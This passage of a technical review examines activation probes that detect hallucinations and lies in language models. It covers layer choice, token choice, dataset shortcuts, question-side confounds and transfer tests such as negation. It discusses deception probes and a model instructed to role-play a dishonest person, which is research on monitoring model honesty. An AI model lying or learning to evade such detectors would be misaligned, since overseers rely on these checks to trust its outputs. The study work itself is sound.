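The validation rule probably led to such early layers because the task was too easy. The words "Yes" and "No" have different activations from the start of the network, and the text that RepE learns from includes the instruction to be dishonest. If many layers separate the validation examples perfectly, choosing the earliest one gives a layer near the input. Validation data from the same source can't reveal this problem or show whether a layer also works on other material, such as negated statements.

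Three of these studies used Llama 3.3 70B and ended up at quite different depths:

| Study | Layers, out of 80 | How the researchers chose them | What the probe had to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | 48, 56, 64, 68 | depths fixed in advance | wrong answers to questions |
| Ying and colleagues | 33 | AUROC across five types of statement | false statements |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 18 to 36 | validation data, or role-play data for two probes | lies |

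A depth that works for one task is therefore weak evidence about another, even in the same model.

### Choosing a layer without labels

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, looked for a criterion that needs no labels. Theirs, called FEPoID (first effective peak of intrinsic dimension), uses the number of independent directions in which a layer's activation vectors vary. To estimate it, they take each answer's vector and measure the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours among the other answers. If the vectors fill a $d$-dimensional region evenly, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ follows

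$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad x \ge 1$$

In one dimension, 83% of the ratios exceed 1.2, but in ten dimensions only 16% do. Plotting the logarithm of the share of ratios above $x$ against $\log x$ gives a straight line with slope $-d$, so the slope of a fitted line gives the dimension $d$.

The dimension usually peaks in the middle layers of the network and often reaches a second, higher peak near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the middle peak reflects meaning and the later peak reflects wording. Their rule discards a peak at layer $\ell$ if the dimension rises at every step from layer $\ell+1$ to layer $\ell+w$ and ends above the peak. It then selects the remaining peak closest to the input. They set $w = 7$, so discarding a peak requires six rises in a row.

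They compared this with several other ways to choose a layer, using the same neural-network probe for each. Validation loss picks the layer whose probe makes the smallest errors on validation data. Curvature picks the layer where the activations change direction least from token to token. Gradient consistency picks the layer where different examples push the probe's weights in the most similar directions. The table gives mean AUROCs over five question-answering and two summarisation datasets.

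| Criterion | Questions, Llama | Questions, Mistral | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Highest dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| Gradient consistency | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |

On Llama's answers to questions, FEPoID beat validation loss by 0.0003, and on TriviaQA alone it scored lower, at 0.752 against 0.786. It also saves little time, taking about 10 seconds for all 32 layers compared with 30 for validation loss. The researcher still has to collect labelled answers for the probe.

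Wang and colleagues developed the criterion after examining how dimension changed across layers on these same question-answering datasets. This is an example of Gelman and Loken's forking paths. The summarisation datasets are a fairer test, since the researchers present them as an extension of the method, and FEPoID did best on both of them with both models. But the AUROCs for Llama's summaries are low under every criterion, and no choice of layer made the detector useful for them.

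### Averaging over depth

Another remedy is not to choose a layer at all. In the method that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, propose, every layer gets its own logistic probe, which reads the last prompt token. Each probe uses one attention head, one of the parallel components that pass information between tokens, and the researchers pick the head that does best on the training data. If $L_l$ is the probe's raw output at layer $l$, before conversion to a probability, the detector score is the plain average over all $m$ layers:

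$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=0}^{m-1} L_l$$

Averaging helps when the layers make partly different mistakes. Let $s$ be the gap between the mean scores of wrong and right answers, divided by the standard deviation within each group. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $m$ equally good layers whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average has

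$$s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/m}}$$

With 32 layers and $\rho = 0.8$, $s$ rises from 1.4 to 1.56 and the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.86. Even layers that mostly agree can raise the AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03.

Guo and colleagues compared the average with the single layer that did best on the training data, using six models and three datasets of true and false statements. The average had a higher AUROC in all 18 conditions, by 0.55 to 5.15 points, with a mean of 89.7 compared with 87.5 for the selected layer. In 14 of the 18 conditions, the selected layer changed when they trained on a different part of the data. With Qwen2.5-7B on the HELM dataset, five training sets gave five different layers. This instability doesn't fully explain the gain, because with Llama 3.1 on HELM, every training set led to the same layer and averaging still added 3.16 points.

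Learning a separate weight for each layer did not improve detection on average. With all the training data, the weighted version scored within 0.72 points of a plain average of the layers in every condition. With a sixteenth of the data, it scored 0.2 to 9.2 points lower, because it has to estimate how every pair of layers varies together.

Lee and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since their average over all layers (0.944) was below their best single layer (0.952). On TruthfulQA, the average was even below the middle layer. Their probes read a layer's full activations, so a single good layer was already strong and the average included many weaker ones. The formula above assumes equally good layers, so it does not cover this case. The single layer in *HalluTracer* may also have been easier to beat, because Guo and colleagues chose it by its performance on the probes' training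 data. This may favour a layer whose probe overfits, and separate validation data might have led to a stronger one.

In a control experiment, picking a random attention head in each layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.7 points. Using the layer's main activations instead of a single head raised the AUROC by 1.8 to 2.3 points on HELM for five models, and changed it by at most 0.5 points on the other two datasets.

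### Which token to read

A probe on the last prompt token predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The model has not written an answer at that point, so this probe can't distinguish between two answers to the same question, whereas a probe on the answer's tokens can. Because these are different tasks, their AUROCs are not comparable.

Among the answer's tokens, analysts usually choose the last, because it is the only one computed from the whole answer. Wang and colleagues found that this works badly when a model keeps writing after it has answered. They limited answers to 30 tokens, and Llama often reached the limit, while Mistral usually stopped after one sentence. They then cut every answer after its first sentence and used the last token of that sentence. This improved all the detectors they tested, including those that don't use activations, and Llama's results improved much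 more than Mistral's.

Cutting the answer can also change whether it is right. Asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama began with "No", then noted that both were American and concluded that the answer was yes. Cutting this answer after its first sentence would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers need to use the same text for the correctness judge and the probe. Otherwise, the probe may be marked wrong for correctly assessing the part it read.

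Orgad and colleagues found that the token containing the exact answer gives the best results. To find that token, the researcher needs either the reference answer or another language model. Using the reference is risky because a wrong answer usually contains no match. If the researcher uses a different token when there is no match, the choice of token reveals the label.

Averaging over all the tokens in the answer avoids the search for the best one. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which averages did worse than the last token, but Ying and colleagues found during tuning that the average did better. Ying and colleagues used short statements with nothing after the claim. A long answer that drifts off topic would add irrelevant tokens to the average.

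### Why simple probes do so well

Researchers have proposed increasingly elaborate classifiers, which adds to the number of possible specifications. Lee and colleagues argue that most of this complexity is unnecessary, at least for prewritten answers. Let $\mu_1$ be the mean activation vector of the hallucinated answers and $\mu_0$ that of the factual ones. The difference $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the *mean shift*. They compared probes that use different parts of the activations:

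| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along $\delta$ only | 0.834 |
| Position along $\delta$ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All activations, no regularisation | 0.928 |
| All activations, strong regularisation ($C = 0.001$) | 0.952 |
| All activations except the direction $\delta$ | 0.499 |

The result in the last row follows from the mathematics and would occur with any dataset, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing $\delta$ gives both groups of training answers the same mean. At $w = 0$, the slope of the logistic-regression loss is proportional to the difference between the two means. When that difference is zero, the best weights are all zero and the probe gives every answer the same score. The result doesn't rule out information that only a non-linear classifier could use.

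In a direct comparison, which gives better evidence, a neural network with 256 hidden units scored within 0.002 of regularised logistic regression in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Aiersilan likewise found differences of at most 0.01.

The mean shift alone is not enough, because the activations are correlated. Suppose one activation differs by 1 between the groups and another doesn't differ at all, both have a variance of 1, and their correlation within each group is 0.8. The mean shift then uses only the first activation and gives an AUROC of 0.76. Subtracting 0.8 times the second activation removes much of the noise from the first and raises the AUROC to 0.88. The best linear weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the groups and $\delta$ is the mean shift. With 4,000 activations, $\Sigma$ has about eight million distinct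 entries. Lee and colleagues estimated it with a method that limits noise in the estimate and reached 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

These findings don't yet apply to answers a model generates itself. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the direction learned from prewritten answers gave an AUROC of 0.477 on 817 generated answers. Lee and colleagues also mention work in which neural networks beat linear probes on free text.

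### Broad plateaus and narrow peaks

The choice of layer matters more when AUROC drops quickly on either side of the best layer. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues found the best AUROC, 0.943, at layer 18, and all five layers from 17 to 21 scored above 0.93. Layers that score this similarly are interchangeable in Del Giudice and Gangestad's sense, so the choice among them is arbitrary. Choosing the one that scores best on the test data raises the AUROC by perhaps 0.01 or 0.02.

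Performance stays similar across the widest range of layers on prewritten answers, which are easier for a probe. On answers that Llama generated for TriviaQA, the layer-selection criteria that Wang and colleagues tested led to AUROCs from 0.557 to 0.786 with the same probe and token. Some of the selected layers are worse, rather than equally reasonable alternatives, so they don't belong in a multiverse analysis. When so few layers work well, the procedure for choosing one is part of the detector, and a researcher should test the two together on new data.

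Unequal tuning is the greater danger when comparing detectors. Lee and colleagues first compared their strongly regularised five-layer average with a last-layer probe that had weaker regularisation ($C = 1$). On instruction-tuned models, the five-layer average had an AUROC of 0.960 and the last-layer probe 0.889, a lead of 0.071. When they gave the last-layer probe the same regularisation, its AUROC rose to 0.921 and the lead shrank to 0.039. The lead was 0.003 over a single well-chosen layer with the same regularisation, which reached 0.957.

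## Datasets that give the answer away

Probes do best on prewritten answers, perhaps partly because the datasets contain clues to the label that are unrelated to truth. If the wrong answers come from a different writer than the right ones, a detector can learn to recognise the writer. It can also learn to predict the label from the question, because models get some kinds of question wrong far more often than others. With either clue, a detector can reach a high AUROC even if it can't tell a true answer from a false one when both answer the same question in the same style.

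### Wrong answers written to order

For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 questions and their right answers from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and had ChatGPT write a false answer to each. They told ChatGPT to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect" and could be about five words longer than the right one. ChatGPT wrote two versions of each false answer and picked the more plausible one. In one item, the right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party". Another false answer is a full sentence, "750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are located in Albany, New York."

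Every right answer comes from HotpotQA and every wrong one from ChatGPT, so recognising the source is enough to label an answer. Models that weren't trained on labelled examples often mislabelled the answers. ChatGPT itself classified only 62.6% of them correctly when it saw them one at a time. But a detector trained on labelled examples can learn the difference in style between the two sources.

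In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared trained and untrained detectors on HaluEval, RAGTruth and their own dataset, TRIVIA+. The errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ are ones that models made without being told to. The table gives AUROCs.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on each dataset | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
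| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, untrained | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |

The fine-tuned model did much better on HaluEval than on RAGTruth, while the untrained judge did about equally well on both. This suggests that the fine-tuned model learned something about how HaluEval's answers are written, because if the false answers were just more blatant, the judge should have found them easier too. But HaluEval also has far more examples to train on (20,000 items, compared with 3,224 in TRIVIA+), and SelfCheckGPT, which needs no training, also did worse on RAGTruth, so the datasets differ in more than wording.

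### PARALLAX and its text-only control

Hussain and Kantarcioglu set out to measure how much the wording shortcut inflates published results. *PARALLAX* covers 22 detection methods, six datasets and twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all the methods only on Llama 3.3 70B. For the other eleven models, they ran four methods on two datasets.

They divided the datasets by whether the model reads a prewritten answer or writes its own. They also computed the AUROC of a control that uses only the text of the answers, without activations or token probabilities. If a detector beat the control by less than 0.05, they attributed its result to the wording of the answers.

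| Dataset | Items | Hussain and Kantarcioglu's description | AUROC of the text-only control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 500 | prewritten | 0.98 |
| Legal | 499 | prewritten | 0.89 |
| MedHallu | 500 | prewritten | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | 1,634 | prewritten | 0.69 |
| HaluBench | 500 | freely generated | 0.77 |
| RAGTruth | 500 | freely generated | not given |

The printed formula for the control is

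$$s = \cos\big(\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the reference answer. TF-IDF turns a text into a list of word counts in which words common across the dataset weigh less. The cosine is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none.

This formula can't have produced the 0.98. It gives both answers in a pair the same score, so across a dataset the right and wrong answers have identical sets of scores and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Comparing each answer with the reference wouldn't explain the figures either, because every right answer would match itself perfectly and the AUROC would be close to 1 on TruthfulQA as well, where the reported figure is 0.69. The appendix gives no other definition. A classifier trained on word frequencies could produce figures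 like these, but that is a guess.

The 0.98 is therefore poor evidence until someone can reproduce it. The case against HaluEval doesn't depend on it, because length alone nearly separates right from wrong among the shortest and longest answers. A separate weakness of the 0.05 rule is that a detector and the control can reach the same AUROC for different reasons, so a close match doesn't prove that the detector relies on wording. A better test would check whether the detector can still separate right from wrong among answers that the control scores similarly.

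A shortcut also helps only the detectors that can pick it up. On HaluEval, 15 of the 22 methods had AUROCs below 0.60.

### The same probe on live answers

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested the shortcut more directly with their own probe, DRIFT, a logistic regression trained on how the activations change between four layers. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's prewritten answers but fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions.

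The new answers also have new labels, and the paper does not name the judge that assigned them. Labelling errors alone probably don't explain the fall in AUROC from 0.96 to 0.62. By the formula for random errors, a fall that large would require labels even less accurate than ROUGE's were on the 200 human-checked answers. Labels as accurate as GPT-4o-mini's were on those answers would have lowered the AUROC only to 0.83. The model's own errors may also be harder to detect than ChatGPT's invented ones, whatever their style.

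A bigger problem is that the starting value is uncertain. Other tables in the paper list DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval as 0.910 and 0.640. The 0.640 comes from a table of cross-dataset tests, in the cell where the probe was both trained and tested on HaluEval. If 0.640 were the right figure for prewritten answers, there would be almost no drop to explain.

### How HaluBench got its answers

PARALLAX's most encouraging results, AUROCs of about 0.91 for two probes, come from HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe as freely generated answers labelled by an automated judge. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, describe a different procedure:

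| Source | Items | Origin of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 10,000 | HotpotQA's right answers and ChatGPT's false ones |
| FinanceBench, DROP, COVID-QA, PubMedQA | 4,000 | half are reference answers, half are reference answers that GPT-4o altered to make them false |
| RAGTruth | 900 | language models answering normally |

About two thirds of HaluBench is therefore HaluEval, and only 6% consists of natural answers. The labels in the four altered datasets were set by how the items were made. Annotators checked 200 of these items and agreed with 94% of the labels. GPT-4o was told to change as little as possible, which should leave fewer clues in the wording than in HaluEval, but the right and wrong answers still come from different writers.

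The control's AUROC of 0.77 on HaluBench is consistent with this. The control scores higher there than on MedHallu or TruthfulQA, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify as affected by the wording shortcut. One of their diagrams shows the control at about 0.50 for both freely generated datasets, but they use 0.77 to calculate DRIFT's lead over the control. DRIFT beats the control by 0.144, so it probably uses more than the clues available to the control. But this result is weak evidence of how well DRIFT would detect a model's own errors.

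RAGTruth's answers are natural, but they came from six older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, so Llama 3.3 was again reading other models' answers. The rerun of DRIFT on HaluEval is the only test in the study where the model clearly wrote the answers being scored.

### When the question predicts the error

Letting the model write its own answers removes the difference in authorship but leaves the questions unchanged. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, studied probes that predict, before a model writes anything, whether its answer will be wrong. They identify three main ways in which such a probe can succeed by classifying the question:

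- **Incomplete reference answers.** ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics". A model that says "mathematics" is right but gets a "wrong" label. If this happens often with questions about people's fields of work, a probe can learn to expect a "wrong" label whenever it sees one.
- **Domain.** A model may know more about science than about history. A probe can then predict more errors on history questions without registering whether the model knows a particular fact.
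- **Question type.** Guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right and almost no open ones. On Mintaka, a set of more complex factual questions, Llama 3 8B answered 73% of yes/no questions correctly but only 40% of those that asked for a number.

There may be many more such patterns, so Seo and colleagues measure their combined effect without having to name them. They call the measure AQE, for approximate question-side effect, and compute it in four steps:

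1. Have Llama 3 8B answer the questions, and label each answer right or wrong.
2. Turn each question into a vector with sBERT, a text-embedding model with only 22.7 million parameters.
3. Train a small classifier to predict Llama's labels from these vectors.
4. Compute the classifier's AUROC on test questions. This is the AQE.

The classifier never receives Llama's activations or token probabilities, so it can only learn which questions Llama tends to get wrong. The AQE was 0.826 on ParaRel, 0.701 on HotpotQA, 0.694 on Explain (requests to explain a person, place or work), 0.684 on HaluEval's questions, 0.681 on SimpleQuestions and 0.667 on Mintaka. A probe of Llama's internal state with an AUROC of 0.80 on ParaRel would do worse than this classifier.

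Seo and colleagues then tried to weaken the shortcuts by removing question types that are easy to guess, or by testing on domains absent from the training data. The last column of the table is the probe's AUROC minus the AQE, calculated before rounding.

| Dataset and version | AQE | Probe on Llama's activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
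| HotpotQA, original | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, fewer types and new domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

For the original HotpotQA and Mintaka, the paper reports differences of 0.122 and 0.085. These don't match its AQE values for the two datasets and seem to come from subtracting HaluEval's figures by mistake.

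The changes also altered which method did best. Seo and colleagues tested a much simpler score, computed by prompting the model to answer in one word and averaging the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On the original ParaRel, this score had an AUROC of 0.692, far below the probe's 0.888. On new domains it reached 0.731 and beat the probe. The same reversal occurred on Mintaka and HotpotQA, though the score's lead on HotpotQA was under 0.01. A single number can carry little information about a question's topic, so the score relied less on topic as a shortcut. But testing on new domains also requires the probe to work on unfamiliar material, so losing the shortcut doesn't fully explain its lower AUROC.

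### What the subtraction can't show

Seo and colleagues treat the difference in the last column as the contribution of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. Since the difference grew in three of the four datasets, they conclude that probes use this information more when the shortcuts are weaker. That conclusion assumes that AUROCs are additive, which they aren't. With an AQE of 0.826, the difference can't exceed 0.174 however much information the activations contain, because AUROC can't exceed 1.

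A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the question and the model's internal state provide independent, normally distributed evidence, and a probe combines the two optimally. Write $z = \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Then

$$z_{\text{both}}^2 = z_{\text{question}}^2 + z_{\text{model}}^2$$

If the internal state alone gives an AUROC of 0.70, adding it to a question-only detector raises the AUROC by 0.03 when that detector starts at 0.826 and by 0.14 when it starts at 0.576. The gain quadruples although the internal state provides the same information.

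For the ParaRel results, the formula gives the internal state an AUROC of 0.78 in the original version and 0.69 on new domains, the opposite of what the subtraction suggests. These values are only illustrative because the independence assumption is rough, but a larger difference is not enough to show that a probe relies more on what the model knows.

Information about the question is also hard to separate from information about the model. An obscure name in a question makes an error more likely because the name was probably rare in the model's training data. If sBERT's vector reflects that a name is obscure, the AQE counts this as information about the question, although it is also evidence about what the model learned in training.

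### Whether difficulty is a fair clue

Someone running a question-answering service wants to know which answers to check, and may not care whether a detector measures the model's self-knowledge. Suppose half the questions are about history, where the model is wrong 60% of the time, and half are about science, where it is wrong 20% of the time. A detector that only recognises the topic has an AUROC of 0.71. Checking only the history answers, which are half of the total, catches 75% of the errors.

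Seo and colleagues accept that a question's domain gives a "naive approximation" of whether the answer will be right, but they object that it is imprecise. A model that is weak on history may still answer many questions about Abraham Lincoln correctly, and a topic-based detector would flag those answers. In the example, the detector can't separate the 60% of history answers that are wrong from the rest. If the service began to receive only history questions, the detector's AUROC would fall to 0.5.

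Question difficulty, like answer length, can help a service find errors without showing that a model's activations reveal what it knows. Reporting the AUROC of a question-only classifier next to the detector's would show how much of the result difficulty could explain.

This defence doesn't apply to every shortcut. Incomplete reference answers help a detector predict mistakes in the labels, which is useless to someone looking for mistakes in the answers. The wording shortcut also fails in a real service, because every answer there comes from the model rather than from HotpotQA.

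### Seven criteria for a detection benchmark

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues propose seven criteria for a dataset used to test detectors. Models should have made the errors naturally, and people should have checked the test labels. The task should involve long retrieved documents, and the errors should include both claims that contradict the documents and claims that the documents don't support. The answers should come from several models and cover several domains. The dataset should also include training labels with realistic mistakes, so that researchers can test how much those mistakes affect a detector.

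None of the 23 existing datasets reviewed meets all seven criteria. The table shows six of these datasets and TRIVIA+, and omits the criterion on types of error.

| Dataset | Natural errors | Human-checked labels | Retrieved documents | Several models | Several domains | Flawed training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| FaithEval | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
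| SelfCheckGPT passages | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| FACTS | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RAGTruth | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Dolly (NC) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| TRIVIA+ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

RAGTruth and Dolly fail only the last criterion, which matters only for detectors that need training. HaluEval fails the two criteria most relevant to wording shortcuts, although it also contains a less-used set of 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses with human labels. The review leaves out HaluBench and TruthfulQA.

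To build TRIVIA+, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues took questions and documents from five existing datasets and had a large commercial model answer them. They kept the questions where its answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1, expecting more hallucinations there, and had two smaller models answer those questions too. Annotators labelled every sentence, and an answer counted as a hallucination if any sentence in it was unsupported or contradicted. Of the 3,224 answers, 35% were hallucinations. The documents average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 in the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

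Detectors did worse on long documents. The untrained judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.712 for documents under 1,000 characters and 0.621 for those over 5,000. The fine-tuned Mistral model's score fell from 0.725 to 0.504. F1 also depends on the share of hallucinations, which may differ between short and long documents.

People found the task hard too. After training, individual annotators were correct about 77% of the time. Agreement among three annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people). Combining up to six votes per answer helps, but the final labels probably still contain mistakes.

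TRIVIA+ can also be used to measure the effect of having a language model serve as both detector and correctness judge. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested a detector that prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three worked examples. With human labels, its F1 was 0.692, just ahead of SelfCheckGPT's 0.675. They then replaced the human test labels with those of a language-model judge, which agreed with people on 74.9% of the answers. The prompted detector's F1 rose to 0.929 and SelfCheckGPT's to 0.763, widening the gap from 0.017 to 0.166.

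## Whether a detector carries over to other data

Researchers got most of the probe results described so far by splitting a dataset, training the probe on one part and testing it on the rest. A high AUROC is evidence that the probe works on new items from that dataset. Some researchers go further and conclude that the probe detects the model's general representation of truth.

Success on held-out items can't show that a detector will work on other data, because a random split leaves the same coincidences in the training and held-out items. Suppose that 95% of a dataset's statements are either true and widely believed or false and not widely believed. A probe that detects only whether a statement is widely believed will be right on about 95% of the held-out items, however many there are. To determine whether the probe detects truth or popularity, researchers need to test it on statements where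 the two differ, such as true statements that few people believe.

### The negation test

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth and changes little else. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used negated statements to test Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which had done well on unseen topics. They rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers, trained them on ordinary statements about six topics, and tested them on scientific facts and on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the share of statements the probes classified correctly.

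| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with the original facts and negated company statements added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

About half the negated statements are true, so guessing would give 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe might have learned instead of truth, including "true and contains no negation". A probe for that property would reject every negated statement and still be right half the time, so the property doesn't explain accuracies below 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get only about 18% right, because negation would turn all its correct verdicts into errors. The actual accuracies lie between 18% and 50%, so the probes probably used a mixture of properties.

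A related problem affected contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without truth labels and requires its probabilities for a statement and its negation to add up to 1. The probes usually met this requirement by detecting which of the two contained the negation, and they classified only 50% to 57% of statements correctly.

### Training on more datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested transfer across a wider range of tasks in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. With Llama 2 7B, a logistic probe trained on TruthfulQA classified 82.3% of held-out TruthfulQA items correctly but averaged only 54.4% on eight other datasets. A probe that used only the mean shift fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. The paper's text gives the loss as 25 points, but its table shows losses of 28 and 26. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3% accuracy on the other datasets.

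They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, and tested on the same eight datasets, which cover three other kinds. The logistic probe now reached 69.2% and the mean-shift probe 70.5%. Ten examples from each training dataset worked about as well as 800, but adding more kinds of task generally raised accuracy.

Some of this improvement may come from shortcuts that the datasets share. GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers for many of them, so a probe could learn GPT-4's style from the training datasets and recognise it in the test datasets. Story Cloze and CoPA supply their own wrong options, so this can't explain the mean-shift probe's results of 73% and 71% on them. But a wrong ending in these datasets is implausible rather than false, so these results are only indirect evidence that the probe detects truth.

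### Comparing the directions of probes

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compared these directions for seven question-answering datasets, including one on biology and two of arithmetic word problems. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers, a language-model judge labelled them, and the main probes used last-layer activations from the end of each answer. The probes transferred among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, but mostly transferred poorly to or from the biology and arithmetic datasets.

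The cosine between two directions is 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). It was above 0.7 for the TriviaQA and NQ pair but below 0.5 for most pairs. Calling the directions "orthogonal" overstates this result. The model has 3,584 activations per layer, so two random directions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore suggest that the probes have something in common.

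The ordinary cosine also gives every dimension equal weight, even though activations hardly vary in most of them. Ying and colleagues instead weight it by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of the two probes. In their experiments, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe $B$ already separates true from false there, a probe whose scores closely follow those of $B$ will do so too. The 98% is therefore largely a restatement of how well the probes transfer, and it doesn't explain why they do.

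### Two readings of joint training

Each team also trained a single probe on all its datasets, and it did nearly as well as probes trained for each dataset. Ying and colleagues concluded that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain often fails to find it. Azizian and colleagues concluded that the datasets have separate directions, because adding the weights of the individual probes worked about as well as joint training. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another.

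Joint training can't show whether a model has a general representation of truth. Suppose truth affects only activation 1 for trivia and only activation 2 for arithmetic. In each case, the mean of that activation differs by 3 between true and false answers, and both activations have noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe trained on trivia uses only activation 1, so its AUROC is 0.98 on trivia and 0.5 on arithmetic. A probe that adds the two activations has an AUROC of 0.93 on both subjects, even though the model has no general representation of truth. On a third subject, where truth affected only activation 3, the combined probe's AUROC would be 0.5.

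Azizian and colleagues ran a stronger test, training on six tasks and testing on the seventh. AUROC dropped substantially whichever task they left out. More complex classifiers didn't help, and neither did the best weighted combination of the six individual probes.

Ying and colleagues' best evidence for a general direction also comes from testing on unseen domains. Probes trained on any one of their five types of statement worked well on the other four. Ying and colleagues also removed the general directions from the activations, trained new probes on what remained, and found directions that worked for only one domain. General and specific directions can therefore exist in the same model. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a 2026 study of fourteen small models, reports that different categories of fact have their own truth directions, arranged in similar ways across models.

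Shared wording probably doesn't explain transfer between such statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023 by training classifiers on the text of the same statements. After training on number comparisons, the text classifier got 49% right on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97%. On the number comparisons, the text classifier reached 97% to 99%, so a probe's high accuracy there is almost no evidence about the model.

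### When a result below chance shows transfer

One transfer result from Ying and colleagues looks like a complete failure. They told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as a lie. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types of statement.

The reversed labels probably explain this. A probe that relied only on literal truth would learn from this dataset to label true statements as lies, so its AUROC on ordinary statements would be close to 0. A probe that used nothing related to literal truth would score about 0.5. The result of 0.28 suggests that the probe relied partly on literal truth, with the sign reversed. The probe would be a bad detector if used unchanged, but its low score doesn't show that the two datasets share no information about truth.

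### Where the reversal happens in the network

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the negation test in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 but high by the middle layers.

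A probe with an AUROC of 0 separates the two classes as well as one with an AUROC of 1, but ranks them in reverse. The early-layer probes probably detect whether the city and country belong together, before the network has combined that fact with the word "not". Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lies along a direction that flips under negation and how much lies along one that doesn't. The shares were about 38% and 10% in layer 7, and about 33% each in layer 12. In the middle layers, the direction that doesn't flip had the larger share. Choosing a layer by how well its probe does on ordinary statements would not reveal these differences, because the probes do almost equally well on them from layer 4 onwards.

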